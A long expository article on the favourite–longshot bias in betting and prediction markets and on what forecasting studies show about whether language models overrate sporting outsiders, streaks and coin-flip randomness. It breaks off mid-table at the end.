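Parlays, which pay only if several separate picks all win, raise a similar question. Moshrefi compared the prices of parlays on Kalshi with the product of the prices of their parts, using only games from the period when individual prices were accurate. For two to four picks, the typical parlay's price matched that product. For eight picks it was 7% higher, and for eleven picks 31% higher, though few parlays had that many. Buyers may have paid extra for a lottery-like bet, or sellers may have charged extra for taking the other side, and we can't tell which from prices alone.

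Some people buy longshots again and again. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked Polymarket accounts by the share of money they had spent on longshots over six months, adjusting for how much they traded and in which categories. Of the accounts in the top tenth that they could rank again six months later, 30.4% were still in the top tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. In the month after each ranking, the top tenth lost 22.0% on longshots and the other accounts lost 20.3%.

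These similar losses suggest that the losses are widely shared, but they are weak evidence against a taste for risk. The researchers take them as evidence that no special group of longshot lovers sustains the bias, but someone who loves longshots should get the same price as anyone else who buys the same contract.

### Overweighting small probabilities

Bettors may instead treat small chances as if they were larger. Economists describe this with a probability-weighting function, which turns the true chance p into w(p), the weight that the chance gets in a decision. Drazen Prelec proposed a widely used form in 1998:

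w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^β)

If β equals one, the weight equals the chance. If β is below one, small chances get too much weight and large ones too little. Green and colleagues estimated β at 0.90 from their racetrack data. For a chance of 1%, −ln p is 4.61. Raising that to the power 0.90 gives 3.95, and exp(−3.95) is 0.019, so the bettor acts as if a 1% chance were 1.9%. The same function turns 10% into 12.0%, 50% into 48.7% and 90% into 87.6%.

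This bettor would accept decimal odds of 52 on a horse whose fair odds were 100, and would lose 48% of the stake on average. The function fits equally well whether the bias is in beliefs or in preferences.

To separate misjudged chances from a love of risk, Snowberg and Wolfers studied bets on several horses at once, such as the exacta, which requires naming the first two horses in order. A bettor who loves risk cares only about the final chance and the payout, while one who misjudges chances may do so at each step. Suppose the first horse has a 10% chance of winning, and the second then has a 10% chance of coming next. With β at 0.90, misjudging each step gives 12.0% × 12.0%, or 1.4%, whereas misjudging the combined chance of 1% once gives 1.9%. Snowberg and Wolfers tested which explanation of simple bets also accounted for the prices of these compound bets. Misjudged chances fit the prices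 better, although Green and colleagues point out that both explanations had large errors.

Kalshi's records distinguish the maker of each trade, who posts an offer, from the taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers lost 10%, and both did worst on cheap contracts. Fees explain part of the takers' losses. On 100 contracts at 5 cents, the taker's fee was about 7% of the price, compared with less than half a percent at 95 cents. But makers paid no fee and still lost on cheap contracts.

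Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about the chance of an event and those with the strongest opinions become takers. If the traders were right on average, makers would profit from the takers' extreme opinions, and would profit most on cheap contracts. The data show the opposite. The model fitted well only when the researchers moved the average belief towards 50%, using the formula

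average belief = p + β(0.5 − p)

This β is different from the one in Prelec's function. Values between 0.06 and 0.12 fitted best, and the researchers chose 0.09, which they describe as a modest bias. It is modest in percentage points, since a 15% chance becomes about 18%. But a 1% chance becomes 5.4%, a much larger distortion than the racetrack estimate of 1.9%.

Polymarket's prices are harder to explain in this way. Its largest errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. With the values estimated elsewhere, neither formula gives errors nearly that large at those prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe add that a general human tendency to misjudge chances should also appear in sports.

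Moshrefi also fitted a version of Prelec's function to the last ten minutes of trading and got an exponent above one. Overweighted longshots would produce this result, although Moshrefi interprets it as the opposite of the usual human distortion. The usual function goes from true chances to the weights people give them, but this one goes from prices to outcomes, and reversing the function turns an exponent of β into 1/β. Moshrefi suggests that traders who are losing overpay for the other side as insurance. That would make favourites too expensive, but in these data they were too cheap.

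### Disagreement and cautious bookmakers

Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977 that disagreement among bettors can make longshots cost too much in a pari-mutuel pool, even if bettors are right on average and have no special taste for risk. Suppose a horse has an 80% chance of beating its only rival, bettors' estimates are spread evenly around 80%, and the track takes no cut. At accurate odds, half the bettors would back the favourite and half the longshot. But the odds in a pool are accurate only if 80% of the money is on the favourite. The favourite's odds must therefore become more generous than its chance justifies before enough people will back it.

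A bookmaker does not have to set odds according to how much is bet on each outcome, but Whelan's model shows why a cautious one might. If the odds give every bet the same expected return, the variance of the bookmaker's profit on a $1 bet is proportional to 1/p − 1, where p is the probability that the bet wins. This is 0.25 for an outcome with an 80% chance and 4 for one with a 20% chance, so the bet on the longshot has 16 times the variance. Bets on the favourite offset some of that risk. The bookmaker can remove the rest by choosing odds that make the total payout the same whoever wins, as in a pool.

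Suppose the favourite in a match has an 80% chance of winning, bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 75% to 85%, and the bookmaker needs 5% of the stakes to cover costs and profit. A bookmaker who ignored risk would offer odds of 1.19 on the favourite and 4.75 on the longshot, and both bets would return an average of 95 cents on the dollar. In Whelan's model, a bookmaker who takes no risk would offer 1.23 and 4.18. The favourite would then return an average of 98 cents and the longshot 84 cents, even though the bettors' average estimate is correct.

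Whelan argues that the result is the same for a bookmaker who spreads the risk over thousands of matches, if that bookmaker weighs average profit against its variance. With a typical aversion to risk, the odds in the model stay close to the riskless ones, and bettors' losses resemble those in the tennis data. This makes the explanation plausible, but it is not direct evidence of why bookmakers set the odds they do. The explanation also cannot account for the bias on Kalshi, which has no bookmaker.

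### Misleading forecasts at the track

Green and colleagues blame the racetracks for much of this difference. Before each race, the track publishes morning-line odds, which are its oddsmaker's forecast of the final odds. The morning-line odds don't affect what a winning bet pays, but they appear on the race card and the board at the track.

Morning-line forecasts rarely go below 1/1 or above 30/1, so they make longshots look better than they are. Odds of 30/1 imply a chance of about 3%, but only 1.1% of the horses with those odds won (83 of 7,869). Odds of 1/1 imply a chance of about 40%, and 56% of those horses won.

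In the researchers' model, casual bettors believe the morning line, which is the track's estimate of the odds. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning, the morning line puts it at 50%, and the track takes 20% of the stakes. The casual bettors split their money evenly, so a dollar bet returns an average of 96 cents on the favourite and 64 cents on the longshot. Professionals, who get a rebate from the track, then bet late on the favourite, which reduces the bias. The rebate covers only part of the track's cut, so they stop betting before the bias is gone.

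Several facts support this account. Late money goes disproportionately to favourites, and tracks with less accurate morning lines had a stronger bias. The correlation between the inaccuracy of a track's morning line and the average return on its horses was −0.63. Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where earlier studies found no bias, publish ratings instead of morning-line odds. The model's predicted returns were wrong by 3.8 cents on average, compared with 7.0 cents for a model based on probability weighting and 9.2 cents for one based on a love of risk.

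That last comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own model, because only that model allows for casual bettors who enjoy gambling for its own sake. Causation may also run the other way. Oddsmakers say they try to predict how the public will bet, so a track whose customers like longshots could end up with a morning line that gives longshots shorter odds.

### Noisy and private information

Random errors can also lead to short odds on longshots. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (Nash, 2018) models two people who form probability estimates that are right on average but vary at random, and then agree odds for a bet. The person who offers the odds loses more from an estimate that is too low than they gain from one that is too high by the same amount.

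Suppose the true chance is 20%, and the estimate used to set the odds is equally likely to be 15% or 25%. The odds are then 6.67 or 4.00, and the average payout is $1.33 or 80 cents for each dollar staked. Over many bets the seller pays out about $1.07 per dollar, and must shorten the odds to break even. If the true chance is 80% and the errors are the same size, the seller overpays by less than half a cent per dollar, so the odds need much less shortening. The argument is theoretical, but it shows that bettors can lose more on longshots even if neither they nor the seller have biased beliefs.

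Private information can have a similar effect in a pool. Imagine 100 bettors with equal stakes who each have an independent 60% chance of picking the winner of a two-horse race. If 60 of them back the same horse, it is almost certain to win, because so many separate opinions would rarely favour the loser by that much. But the pool gives the horse an implied probability of only 60%. In Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's 2010 model of this effect, the bias grows as the number of informed bettors rises.

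The evidence from prediction markets is mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided Polymarket's longshot purchases into four groups by how much trading had already taken place. Buyers lost 28.7% in the busiest group and between 4% and 7% in the others, which is consistent with the model. But on Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the contracts with the least trading. Neither result tests the model directly, because neither market is a pari-mutuel pool.

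### What a model could learn from each cause

The bias probably has different causes in different markets. Morning lines can't explain it in tennis odds, nor can bookmakers' caution explain it in a racetrack pool. Bettors' misjudgment of the chances could contribute in all of these markets, and the compound bets and the Kalshi model support that explanation, but it does not easily account for Polymarket's accurate sports prices.

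A language model could learn to overestimate outsiders' chances from previews and forum posts that regularly do so. It could also learn a preference for longshots from tipsters who praise big payouts and dismiss short-priced favourites. That preference might affect which bets the model recommends without changing the probabilities it gives.

The large models that Bini and colleagues tested showed no human-like probability weighting, but the question gave them the chances, so the test did not measure whether they would misjudge a longshot's chance when estimating it themselves.

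Bookmakers' caution and the workings of a betting pool can bias published odds even if no bettor is biased. A model that learned to associate each team with its usual odds could therefore overrate longshots even if every sentence about the teams in its training text was accurate. Removing the tables of odds from that text might reduce this bias, but removing tipsters' opinions would not.

Morning lines are written forecasts that overstate the chances of longshots, so they could be the most direct way for a model to learn this error. A model trained on enough race cards could learn these forecasts even if bettors had corrected them by the start of the race.

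Researchers could use the comparison between moneyline and spread bets to find the source of a model's error. They would ask the model for a game's expected margin and, in a separate conversation, for the underdog's chance of winning. If the margins were accurate but the chances were too high, the model's estimates of team strength would be sound, and the error would be in its estimates of how often weaker teams win.

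The size and shape of the error would still not show where it came from. Bürgi and colleagues' formula for Kalshi's traders is a simple case of compression, so a model that compressed all its forecasts by 9% would match the traders' average belief exactly.

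## Do language models overrate longshots?

A model overrates longshots if, when it forecasts without access to odds, the events it rates as unlikely happen less often than it predicts. If it fully shares bettors' usual bias, likely events will also happen more often than it predicts. No published study appears to have tested this on sporting outsiders. The closest studies have conflicting results, and in most of them the models had access to prices set by people.

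### Why caution looks like a betting bias

Suppose a model works out the right chance of every event but then pulls each answer towards 50%. The usual description of this uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a 5% chance, the log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. If the model multiplies this by 0.8, it gets −2.36, which converts back to a chance of 8.7%. The same multiplication turns 95% into 91.3%.

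| True chance | Stated chance | Fair decimal odds | Apparent return at fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 100 | +147% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 20 | +73% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 1.25 | −6% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 1.05 | −4% |

At odds of 20, a bet on an outsider with a 5% chance of winning breaks even on average. Someone who believed the model's figure of 8.7% would expect a profit of 73%, or 65% after a bookmaker's margin of 5%. The favourite would look like a losing bet, so a bettor who trusted this model would back only outsiders, even though none of its forecasts is wrong by more than five percentage points.

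These numbers are almost the same as a biased bettor's. Bürgi and colleagues' formula for Kalshi's traders turns 5% into about 9% and 95% into about 91%. The two patterns differ clearly only for more extreme events. For example, a 1% chance becomes 2.5% for the cautious model and 5.4% for the average trader.

Models seem to be cautious for reasons unconnected with betting. In *AIA Forecaster*, a paper on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report that models often give about 60% to an event whose true chance is more like 85%. Even when the outcome was certain, models often answered 95%, with explanations such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." Changing the prompt did little to reduce this caution. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes it, but they did not test the idea.

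A prompt can also encourage caution. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, tells models not to forecast 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain, because the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most heavily. This is good advice for a forecaster, but a researcher who used similar instructions and found that a model overrated longshots might be measuring the effect of the prompt.

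Checking only the low forecasts can mislead too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%. The estimates were too high in all five probability bands. The lowest band alone would have looked like longshot bias, but the model was just as wrong about the problems it expected to resolve. It was overestimating its own abilities, which may be a poor guide to how it would rate a football team.

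### The 2026 World Cup

The most detailed comparison with a bookmaker is in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026). The researchers had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches: Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode. About 24 hours before each match, every assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money. The researchers settled the bets at bookmakers' opening odds and used the same odds, with the margin removed, as a fifth forecaster.

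| | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log loss | Bets | Return on stakes | Bets against the market's favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – | – |

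The market had the best Brier score, but its lead over Claude was only 0.0017. Claude and Grok did slightly better than the market on log loss. In the 32 knockout matches, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok also had better Brier scores than the market. These differences are too small to show which forecaster is better.

The models' forecasts were also very close to the market's. Each model's probability that the first-named team would win correlated with the market's at between 0.97 and 0.99, and all four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92%. Gemini mentioned them in only 12%, yet its forecasts followed the market almost as closely. It may have used the odds without mentioning them, or the football news may have led it to the same numbers. Since all four could look up the odds, the study can't show what they would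 have forecast without them.

All four models were underconfident about their top picks. Claude's top picks were right 66% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than its forecasts implied, and Gemini's were right about 7 points more often than implied. Luck typically shifts this gap by about 5 points over 104 matches, so Claude's is larger than luck usually produces.

But the market made the same error. Favourites that it priced at about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Only the heavy favourites, at about 81%, won as often as expected. Any forecaster who followed the odds would therefore have looked underconfident. This could be the ordinary favourite–longshot bias or a tournament with unusually few upsets, and a single tournament is not enough to tell which.

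The calibration check also covered only the highest of the three probabilities in each forecast. If the favourite's probability was too low, the one that was too high could have been the draw's and not the outsider's. The study therefore did not measure longshot bias directly.

Claude's bets look more like a bettor's error. It bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, often on draws and underdogs, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. A small amount of compression could produce this pattern. Suppose the market puts a match at 62% for the favourite, 22% for the draw and 16% for the outsider, and a model says 59%, 23% and 18%. The differences are so small that they would barely affect a correlation. But the model's figure for the outsider is one-eighth higher than the market's, which is more than enough to cover a 5% margin, so the outsider looks like a good bet and the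 favourite a bad one.

A taste for long odds could also explain the bets. Checking whether each bet was profitable according to Claude's own stated probabilities would separate this from misjudged chances. If it was, the forecasts were to blame; otherwise, Claude was choosing outsiders for some other reason. Ding and colleagues released the probabilities, stakes and odds, so anyone can do this calculation. They report that Claude tended to stake slightly more when it was less confident (correlation −0.20), because it put larger amounts on bets against the market that it regarded as good value.

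The 24% loss is weak evidence on its own because it comes from about 42 bets. With equal stakes at odds of 4, luck alone would typically move the return on that many bets by about 26 percentage points in either direction. The tournament also suited favourites. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, or 10%. Even in ordinary seasons, the least likely tenth of bets in Hegarty and Whelan's European football data lost 17%. Grok made 33% on its five bets against the market, although Ding and colleagues conclude that such bets lost money for all four models. Five bets are too few to support a conclusion either way.

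After each match, the models received the score and explained what they had missed. The most common reasons for wrong picks were overlooking the underdog's defensive organisation (62% of wrong picks) and giving too much weight to the quality of the favourite's squad (40%). Ding and colleagues suggest that future systems should give less weight to a favourite's talent when it faces a well-organised defence. But favourites won more often than the models forecast, so lowering every favourite's chances would have made the forecasts worse. Explanations of wrong picks mostly describe matches that the favourite failed to win and leave out those in which the favourite's talent was enough.

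### Calibration at the two ends

Prediction markets supply far more questions than one tournament. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which collects live questions from Kalshi and records models' probabilities before the answers are known. The results cover 72,136 yes-or-no contracts on 1,367 events, 76% of them sports events. All 23 models received the same news and the current market prices.

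The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 4.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2 for GPT-5, 4.3 for Grok 4, 6.0 for Llama 4 Scout and 6.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The market's gap was 6.9, so all five models were better calibrated than the prices in their prompts. They may have corrected some of the market's bias, but this measure can't show it because it doesn't distinguish probabilities that are too high from ones that are too low. A model that assigns 5% to events that happen 1% of the time gets the same score as one that assigns 5% to events that happen 9% of the time.

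Yang and colleagues also show calibration by probability range for the best- and worst-calibrated models. The two were similar in the middle, but the best model, OpenAI's o3, was much better at the ends. Events that it put below 10% almost never happened, and those above 90% almost always did. This counts against a gross error, but a range of 0% to 10% is too wide to reveal a longshot bias. If a model gave 8% to outsiders that win 2% of the time, its forecasts would look good on the chart because these outsiders almost never win. But someone who bet on them at the odds corresponding to 8% would lose three quarters of their money.

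The study describes models as more conservative than the market, especially when the market was nearly certain. But that comparison used only contracts that ended in "yes", which makes any less-informed forecaster look cautious. For example, a market might correctly give half of all events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events and always says 50% would also be perfectly calibrated, because half of them happen. Among the events that happen, the market's average forecast would be 82% and the forecaster's would be 50%, so the forecaster would look timid despite having no bias. To find compression toward 50%, researchers would have to include the contracts that ended in "no".

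Simulated bets on the forecasts have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues bet $1 on "yes" whenever a model's probability was at least as high as the price, and on "no" otherwise. GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar, and the market's own probabilities returned 90. But under this rule, a forecaster who agrees exactly with the price always buys "yes". Events had an average of 53 contracts each, so most "yes" contracts were probably longshots, and the market's 90 cents is roughly the return on buying longshots indiscriminately, which is easy to beat.

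Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, found almost the opposite of compression. The study gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with summaries of related news articles. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about likely ones. GPT-4.1's forecasts were accurate up to about 70%, but events it rated likelier than that happened much less often than it forecast. Qwen3-32B was nearly certain of some events that happened only half the time. A bettor who followed these forecasts would overpay for favourites. Nel (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, also found frontier models overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions.

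Lu also asked the models to write a scene, set on the day of the result, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question, instead of asking for a probability directly. With this prompt and the same news articles, two versions of Claude Sonnet gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The direction of a model's error can therefore depend on how the question is asked, so it is risky to treat a single calibration chart as evidence of a fixed trait.

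Lu's headline figures are Brier scores of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3, the best model. The experts' figure appears to be their median score across questions, whereas o3's is an average, so the two may not be directly comparable. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered only 157 of the questions.

For football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports no consistent calibration bias. Seven model versions with different levels of access to information forecast a home win, a draw or an away win 24 hours before each match. The calibration curves mostly followed the ideal line but departed from it in several ranges. However, the researchers averaged the seven versions' forecasts before checking calibration, so a version that overrated longshots could have cancelled out one that underrated them. The models were more accurate when they were more confident,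 with their most likely result being right 73.1% of the time when their stated confidence was relatively high and 49.8% when it was low.

The strongest evidence of compression comes from attempts to undo it. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of their system's forecasts by 1.73, which pushes every forecast away from 50%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A factor of 2.27 would have worked best. The factor of 1.73 already turns a forecast of 5% into 0.6%. If that correction were right for longshots, the original 5% forecast would have been about eight times too high.

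The result doesn't show that language models overrate longshots. The factor that gives the best Brier score depends mainly on forecasts nearer the middle, and most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Forecasts of 5% could already have been correct without making much difference to the score.

The system also combined ten runs for each question, and combining forecasts can make them too cautious even when each one is well calibrated. Suppose ten people each know a different piece of good news about a team, and each gives it a 70% chance. Someone who knew all ten pieces would go higher, but the average is still 70%. The human experts on ForecastBench had the same problem, and the best correction factor for their combined forecasts was 1.72. Needing this correction is therefore not a sign of a bias specific to models, let alone one learned from bettors.

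### Forecasts without odds

Several studies have kept prices away from models, though none of them checked longshots in particular. Alur and colleagues did so most carefully. They left the price out of the prompt and blocked the largest prediction-market sites from the model's searches. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets, the Brier scores were:

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
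|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so a model that saw the price but had no news would have done better to repeat it than to adjust it. With search, the models added something useful. Prices clearly affected the forecasts, but the models did not just copy them. The scores can't show whether hiding the price made the low forecasts too high, since that would require calibration by probability range with and without the price.

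The advantage over the market also disappeared on a harder set of questions. Alur and colleagues took 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, and forecast each one on five dates. Their full system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. They left out sport, so this set contains no sporting longshots.

Yang and colleagues also varied whether the models saw news and prices for 100 of their events. Forecasts were best with both, nearly as good with prices alone, and worst with neither. Here too, they compared only average Brier scores.

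Li and colleagues' question-only forecasts are closer to what a test of inheritance needs. On sports questions that settled from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude versions scored between 0.195 and 0.208. The researchers describe the models' forecasts as hedged, and report that the average correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.42 on the older questions to 0.62 on the newer ones. This could happen if every model stayed close to 50%, or if they were all confident about the same wrong answers.

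A comparison with Polymarket has the same ambiguity. For *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Halldórsson (2026) collected daily forecasts from six models on 53 live markets in the summer of 2025. The models received summaries of recent news but not the market price. The market was more accurate than every model at the start, middle and end of each market's life. The median difference in Brier score was no more than about 0.005 in the least traded markets and usually above 0.07 in the others.

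The market's errors were mostly close to zero, so a difference of 0.07 is roughly what a model would get by giving a 27% chance to something the market had correctly ruled out. The cause could be compression, but it could also be lack of information, because traders may have known something the news summaries left out. The thesis has 14,099 pairs of forecasts and prices, but they concern only 53 outcomes, which is too few to measure how often longshots win. Its models were also fairly old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the worst of them.

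In a pilot for his thesis, Halldórsson gave the models the full text of the news articles, and their forecasts drifted towards 50%. He then switched to short summaries. It seems that giving a model too much text can be enough to pull its forecasts towards the middle, even if none of the text is about betting.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies gave models altered odds, and none measured models' estimates of sporting outsiders' chances with the odds hidden. A direct test would do both. Researchers would pick events that take place after the models' release, in sports such as horse racing and tennis, where the direction of bettors' error is known. Each model would forecast the same events in separate conversations with no odds and no search, with the real odds, and with false odds. For example, the false odds might imply a 10% chance for an outsider that the market puts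 at 5%. If the false odds raised the model's forecast from 5% to 9%, its forecast with the real odds would also mostly reflect the price.

Offering the same models bets in another set of conversations would show whether they choose longshots that their own forecasts say are bad value.

The number of outsiders matters more than the number of matches. Suppose outsiders win 1% of the time and a model gives them a 2.5% chance, as in the example of the cautious model. Researchers would need about 400 such outsiders for the gap to be three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. They would need about 1,100 to detect the smaller error that Green and colleagues estimated for racetrack bettors, who treated a 1% chance as 1.9%. They should also split forecasts below 10% into narrower ranges, because most betting losses occur there.

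Having the same models also forecast unlikely events that people rarely bet on, such as heavy rain in a particular town, would help separate general caution from an error learned from bettors. If multiplying the log-odds by 0.8 described the models' errors on rain as well as on racing, caution would be enough to explain them. Baseball and ice hockey would provide another check, since bettors' errors in those sports have no consistent direction. Caution should affect forecasts for outsiders in every sport, whereas an error learned from bettors should be larger in racing and tennis than in baseball and ice hockey.

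Asking about the same horse in two ways can also help distinguish a learned longshot bias from caution. Suppose a horse has a 10% chance of winning in a field of twenty. If asked whether this horse will win, a cautious model whose estimates drift towards 50% will give it more than 10%. If the model must instead divide 100% among all the runners, caution will pull its estimates towards equal shares of 5%, so it will give the horse less than 10%. A model that had learned to overrate such horses should give this one more than 10% both times.

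## Do language models share bettors' errors about streaks, home sides and famous teams?

Spins of a roulette wheel are independent, so five reds in a row do not change the chance of red on the sixth spin. Someone who then bets on black because it is "due" commits the gambler's fallacy. Someone who has won three bets and places more because they feel lucky has a hot-hand belief, the expectation that a run of successes will continue. The chances at a roulette table are known exactly, so these errors are easier to identify than misjudging an outsider's chances in a horse race.

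### Streaks in the casino

Croson and Sundali (2005), in *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, looked for both errors in videotapes of 904 spins at one casino roulette table in Reno, Nevada, and found "small but significant biases". About half the players tended to avoid numbers that had come up often, and the rest tended to choose them. After a win, 62 players placed more bets on average than after a loss, and 32 placed fewer. Some of the 62 may simply have had more chips to bet with. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, also report that only some people show the gambler's fallacy when they predict sequences.

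The same person can hold both beliefs. In an experiment by the psychologists Ayton and Fischer, people expected roulette outcomes to reverse, but expected another sequence with the same statistical properties to continue. Ayton and Fischer suggest that both expectations come from experience. Human performance often runs in streaks, while many natural events resemble drawing cards from a pack without putting them back, where reversals are more likely. After three red cards from a full pack, for example, the chance that the next card is black is 26/49, or 53%.

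A model that learned from human text might therefore expect a streak on a roulette wheel to end and a person's run of successes to continue. A test would need to include both kinds of sequence to detect both expectations.

### Betting on winning teams

Sports bettors also follow streaks. Paul, Weinbach and Humphreys (2011), in *The Belief in the “Hot Hand” in the NFL*, studied the bets that four online bookmakers took on 1,278 American football games. Teams that had won their last two games attracted a share of the bets about three percentage points higher than other teams at the same point spread. The effect of four-game streaks was less consistent, perhaps because such streaks are rare. They also found that basketball teams on winning streaks attract more bets (Paul, Weinbach and Humphreys, 2011, *Revisting the "Hot Hand" Hypothesis in the NBA Betting Market*). Simply betting against these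 teams did not make money in either sport.

That could mean bookmakers ignored the bettors' enthusiasm when they set the spread, or that the enthusiasm was justified. The economists Sinkey and Logan found a market where bookmakers did appear to adjust the spread to counter hot-hand beliefs, which made favourites more expensive and left profitable bets on the other side. But this seems unusual. Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2021), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, reviewed over 600 tests of betting strategies and concluded that predictable errors in the spreads exist but are too small to exploit.

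The best evidence of an actual error comes from price changes before games. In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, Moskowitz analysed more than 100,000 bets across four American sports. Between the opening and close of betting, prices moved towards teams with good recent results, but on average those teams won no more often than the opening prices implied. For example, if bettors push a team's implied probability of winning from 50% to 52% because of its recent form, such teams still win 50% of the time on average. The opening price already correctly reflected form, so the bettors were counting it twice.

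### What three coin flips reveal

For thirty years, many psychologists regarded the hot hand as an illusion. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that basketball players were no more likely to score after making several shots in a row than at other times. Players and coaches refused to believe it, and their refusal became a standard example of human irrationality.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the statistics. Flip a fair coin three times, write down each flip that comes straight after a head, and calculate the share of those flips that are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

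| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences have a head in the first two flips, so a share can be calculated for each. The average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or 5/12, although the coin is fair. The eight recorded flips together include four heads and four tails, as expected. Averaging by sequence gives a lower figure because heads that follow heads tend to be bunched in the same sequences. HHH contains half of the recorded heads but counts as only one of the six sequences.

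The gap shrinks as sequences get longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only about 35%.

Miller and Sanjurjo turn this into a bet. A ticket costs $5, and a fair coin is flipped four times. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no flip follows a head, the coin is flipped another four times. The ticket is worth only $4, though the bet looks fair. Four of the 16 possible sequences win, six lose and six lead to a replay, so the chance of winning is 4/10.

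The 1985 study measured each player's shooting in the same way. A player with no hot hand should have appeared to shoot worse after a streak, so players who appeared to shoot equally well were actually shooting better. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this and found significant streak shooting in the original data, with large effects. They conclude that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion, but add that people may still believe in it too strongly.

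A model that expects a basketball player's streak to continue is therefore not necessarily making an error. It would be making one if it overestimated the chance that the streak continues, as Moskowitz's results suggest bettors do for teams. Roulette remains a clearer test because a wheel's spins are independent of each other.

The same mistake in averaging may help explain why the gambler's fallacy persists. Someone who watches many short sequences of coin flips, and remembers how often heads followed heads in each without noting how many flips that share came from, will conclude that heads follow heads less than half the time. A language model has less reason to make this mistake, because in pretraining it predicts every piece of text in turn, so a record of real coin flips would give each flip equal weight. If a model has the gambler's fallacy, it more likely learned it from sequences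 that people made up or from what people wrote about luck.

### Asking a model to be random

The simplest way to test a model for the fallacy is to ask it for a series of random coin flips. Most people who try this switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs do not look random to them. A fair coin flipped 50 times produces a run of five or more identical results about 80% of the time.

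Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models to simulate a weighted coin. For each of 13 weights, they collected 200 sequences from each model and kept the first 50 flips of each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced fewer long runs than a real coin would, and the number of tails stayed much closer to the requested percentage. A real coin that lands on tails 51% of the time will often give 20 or 30 tails in 50 flips.

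A simple rule reproduced part of this behaviour. If p is the requested chance of tails, the rule sets the chance that the next flip is tails at

2p − (share of tails in the last five flips)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With p at 0.5, four tails in the last five flips lower the chance of another to 0.2, and five tails lower it to zero. This is the gambler's fallacy written as a formula.

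Unlike the other models, the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT produced sequences that mostly ended up repeating tails when the researchers asked for more tails than heads. Its sequences were also more varied than chance would produce, while the other models reused the same fragments. Models older than GPT-3.5 did not produce human-looking sequences. When the requested chance was exactly 50%, the newer models mostly just alternated heads and tails, so Bigelow and colleagues reported their main results for 51%.

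In *Evaluating Binary Decision Biases in Large Language Models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) replaced heads and tails with "yes" and "no". They tested three OpenAI models with two methods, asking for one answer per request or for a list of 100 answers. These are the results for the prompt "Answer randomly, yes or no":

| Model | "Yes" when asked for one answer | "Yes" in lists of 100 | "Yes" straight after another "yes" in lists |
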